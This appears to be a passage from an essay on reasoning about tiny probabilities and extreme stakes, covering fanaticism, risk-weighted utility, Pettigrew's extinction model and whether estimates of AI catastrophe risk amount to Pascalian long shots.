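Recklessness has its own paradoxes. In the St Petersburg gamble, you toss a fair coin until it lands tails. You get 2 units of value if that happens on the first toss, 4 if it happens on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. The expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Whatever you won, you would rather exchange it for another go. The gamble is therefore better than each of its own possible results, which makes little sense if a gamble is only as good as what it might give you.

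Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem extends beyond expected value, which some people blame for it. Any reckless theory allows a similar gamble if it also accepts transitivity and a very weak principle: one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Reckless people also become obsessed with infinite rewards. If a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than any guaranteed finite life, the same tiny chance of living for ever must be better too. A planner who reasons like this would give up any finite benefit, including certain protection from every finite catastrophe, for any chance of an infinite reward, and would reconsider only if the reward were proved impossible.

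### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less bad than the alternatives. The most common objection to fanaticism is that it seems absurd, and Wilkinson replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are good evidence against ignoring a 1% risk, but weaker evidence against ignoring a risk of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. People who are wrong to treat 1% as zero might still be right to treat a probability 98 powers of ten smaller as zero.

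Nicholas Smith argues that practical decisions need tolerances: people may ignore probabilities below some small threshold because they can't be required to follow any rule with perfect precision. But then they can't be required to follow the threshold rule with perfect precision either, so they may also ignore probabilities up to twice the threshold, then three times, and eventually every probability. Smith could reply that one margin of error is enough, but he would have to explain why the original rule needs a margin and the threshold rule doesn't.

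Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for such gambles to average out. Wilkinson replies that moral choices affect the whole world and a great many people make them, so some fanatical choices will eventually succeed. This works for one-in-a-billion chances if they are independent, but not for Dyson's Wager. Even if eight billion people each had a separate chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the chance that any of them succeeded would be less than 1 in 10⁹⁰. Wilkinson also suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but justifying a $2,000 donation that way requires a large assumption about the universe.

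Wilkinson's case for fanaticism starts with a sequence like the devil's trades, but he admits that an opponent might happily refuse one of the trades. Two further arguments are meant to make refusal harder to defend. The first is that people who reject fanaticism have to let their choices depend on events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. The second is that they must sometimes decline to rank two options the way they already know they would if they learned more.

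In reply, Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) examines the second of these arguments and Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant places. It finds that the general principles behind them count against fanaticism, that restricted versions support it, and that every remaining consistent view is strange. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* argues more confidently that common sense can survive, because some arguments for fanaticism cause trouble only for the less plausible moderate views and others raise difficulties that fanatics also face.

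Tarsney (2026) argues in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and its opposite. This middle position fits the debate well, since each side has shown that the other's view has absurd consequences. It helps planners less, because two planners with the same evidence could make opposite decisions about Dyson's Wager and both be rational.

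### When caution counts against survival

Some people would rather avoid bad outcomes than maximise the average. Richard Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys each new species as much as the last. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

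Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows for this kind of caution. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and gives each one

weight = R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better).

R represents the person's attitude to risk. If R(p) = p, the weights are ordinary probabilities. If R(p) = pᵏ with k above 1, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones less. At k = 1.5, Sheila would rather be sure of seeing 36 species than have an even chance of seeing 100.

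Cautious people are especially keen to prevent many catastrophes. With k at 1.5, a planner would give the invented system's 1% chance of disaster a weight of 1.5%, and so treat its 10,000 expected deaths a year as almost 15,000. Halving the risk would then count as saving about 7,500 lives a year instead of 5,000.

Extinction is different, because the worst outcome may be a long future full of suffering. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers four possible futures and measures their value in years of extraordinarily happy human life. Each long future lasts a billion years, with ten billion people alive at any time.

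| Future | Value | Probability | Probability × value (trillions) | Weight at k = 1.5 | Weight × value (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 32 million | 0.3 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | 99% | 0.1 | 98.5% | 0.1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | 0 | 1.5% | 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 | 1 in 6.7 million | −1.5 |

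A charity that lowers the chance of extinction makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. In Pettigrew's model, lowering the extinction risk by 1 in 100,000 adds an expected one billion happy years. But once the planner applies the cautious weights, the possible misery outweighs everything else, and the best choice is a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity.

The theory's grim conclusion comes mainly from giving the wonderful but improbable future about a three-hundredth of its ordinary weight. The extra weight on the miserable future, which gets 1.5 times its ordinary weight, is a fairly small part of the reason.

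The conclusion is also sensitive to the invented probabilities. The model assumes that the miserable future has a 1 in 10 million chance. At k = 1.5, preventing extinction becomes the better choice if that chance is below about 1 in 24 million. If it is below about 1 in 100 million, even someone with k at 2 or 3 should prevent extinction, because the mediocre future alone then outweighs the misery. Nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of ten. Pettigrew shows that the result survives large changes in the probability of extinction, but the probability of the miserable future is a weaker point in the model.

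We might also value more than pleasure. If art, science and friendship made the happy future three times as good, with no matching evil in the miserable one, preventing extinction would win at k = 1.5. At k = 1.6, the happy future would have to be about nine times as good. Pettigrew also considers charities that spend some of their money on making the future better if there is one. A little of this spending is enough for preventing extinction to win at k = 1.5, but not for people who are somewhat more cautious. This gives us a reason to care about the kind of future a measure leads to. That is particularly relevant to AI, because a measure that keeps people in control of AI could also make some miserable futures less likely.

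Pettigrew thinks this can apply even to people who are not cautious themselves. In Pettigrew's example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader can't consult them. Three would rather turn back than risk a dangerous stretch, and five would go on. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious. Since most people are cautious, even a bold philanthropist might have to act cautiously on humanity's behalf. But the climbers can try again another day, while extinction would be permanent and would override the wishes of nearly everyone who wants humanity to continue.

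Many readers will conclude that something in the argument must be wrong, but Pettigrew doesn't say whether to reject the theory of value, the theory of risk or neither. Risk aversion alone doesn't prevent fanaticism. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, Buchak's theory gives every probability above zero some weight, so a large enough benefit still justifies acting on a tiny probability unless utility has a limit. At k = 1.5, a one-in-a-billion chance gets a weight of about 1 in 32 trillion, which a mugger can offset by promising a larger benefit.

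### Is AI risk a long shot?

The published estimates of AI risk mentioned so far, such as Ord's 10% and the lower median of 5% in the survey of AI researchers, are far above one in a billion. For all causes together, Pettigrew quotes Ord's estimate of one in six and an August 2022 estimate of one in 50 for human extinction by 2100, from users of the forecasting site Metaculus.

The last two figures differ by a factor of about eight, partly because Ord includes disasters that people survive but never recover from. That is less than one nine, whereas the probability in Dyson's Wager is about a hundred powers of ten away from both. The estimates by Ord and Metaculus date from 2020 and 2022, so they don't reflect AI systems released since then.

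We don't need a special theory of tiny probabilities to take a risk of a few per cent seriously. People buy insurance against much less likely losses, and engineers wouldn't accept a 5% chance that a bridge will collapse. A 5% chance of eight billion deaths is also terrible under bounded utility or ordinary risk aversion, at least for someone who doesn't expect survival to lead to something worse. Even Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000, the most permissive in the previous section, wouldn't exclude a 5% risk, which is 500 times larger.

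The percentages can fairly be criticised as guesses, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against, and experts who share the same assumptions could all be wrong together. But a reader would need enormous confidence that the estimates are wrong to reduce a few per cent to a Pascalian probability. A reader who is 99% sure that they are baseless and the true risk is zero, and otherwise accepts 5%, is still left with an overall risk of 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

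Such doubts matter much more when deciding where to spend money. Wilkinson cites an estimate that in 2019 the Against Malaria Foundation prevented the death of a young child for every $3,710 it received. The invented research programme saves an expected life for $125, so it looks about 30 times as cost-effective. If the sceptical reader is right to divide the risk by 100, and the programme removes the same fraction of what is left, its cost per expected life saved rises to $12,500 and the malaria charity is the better choice.

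The programme's effect on the risk is even harder to estimate than the risk itself. If its chance of preventing a catastrophe is 1 in 1 million instead of 1 in 1,000, each expected life saved costs $125,000. A defender might count 10¹⁶ future lives to make the programme look cost-effective again. The argument would then depend on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit, so the objections to fanaticism would apply even though the risk of catastrophe was still 5%.

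### Votes, vaccines and donations

Many ordinary, well-understood actions each have only a tiny chance of making a difference. Suppose a vaccination has a 1-in-100,000 chance of saving a life. A person who ignored such small chances wouldn't bother with it, but vaccinating ten million people would save about 100 lives on average. Likewise, one vote might have a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election. If the better candidate's policies would be worth $1,000 each to 100 million people, the vote is worth an average of $10,000 to them combined, even though it will almost certainly not change the result.

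Similarly, the donor's chance is only one in a billion because she pays for only a millionth of the programme. If all one million donors ignored their own chances, they would lose the programme's whole 1-in-1,000 chance of saving everyone. A useful check is to ask what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same.

| | One person's chance of making the difference | Number of people | Expected successes |
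|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 1 in 100,000 | 10 million | 100 |
| Donation to the AI programme | 1 in a billion | 1 million | 0.001 |
| Dyson's Wager | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 8 billion | Less than 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

The comparison with vaccination makes the AI programme look more likely to do some good than it is. Ten million separate vaccinations succeed or fail largely independently, so they are almost certain to save somebody. The million donors all depend on the same research, so they succeed or fail together, and there is a 99.9% chance that their $1 billion prevents nothing. Voters and vaccine makers also have good evidence that votes decide elections and that vaccines work, while nobody has comparable evidence about how much safety research lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe.

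A government can spread its spending across many hazards in a way that the donors can't. If it funded 100 programmes against separate hazards, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, it would have a 9.5% chance of preventing at least one catastrophe. With 1,000 such programmes, the chance would be 63%.
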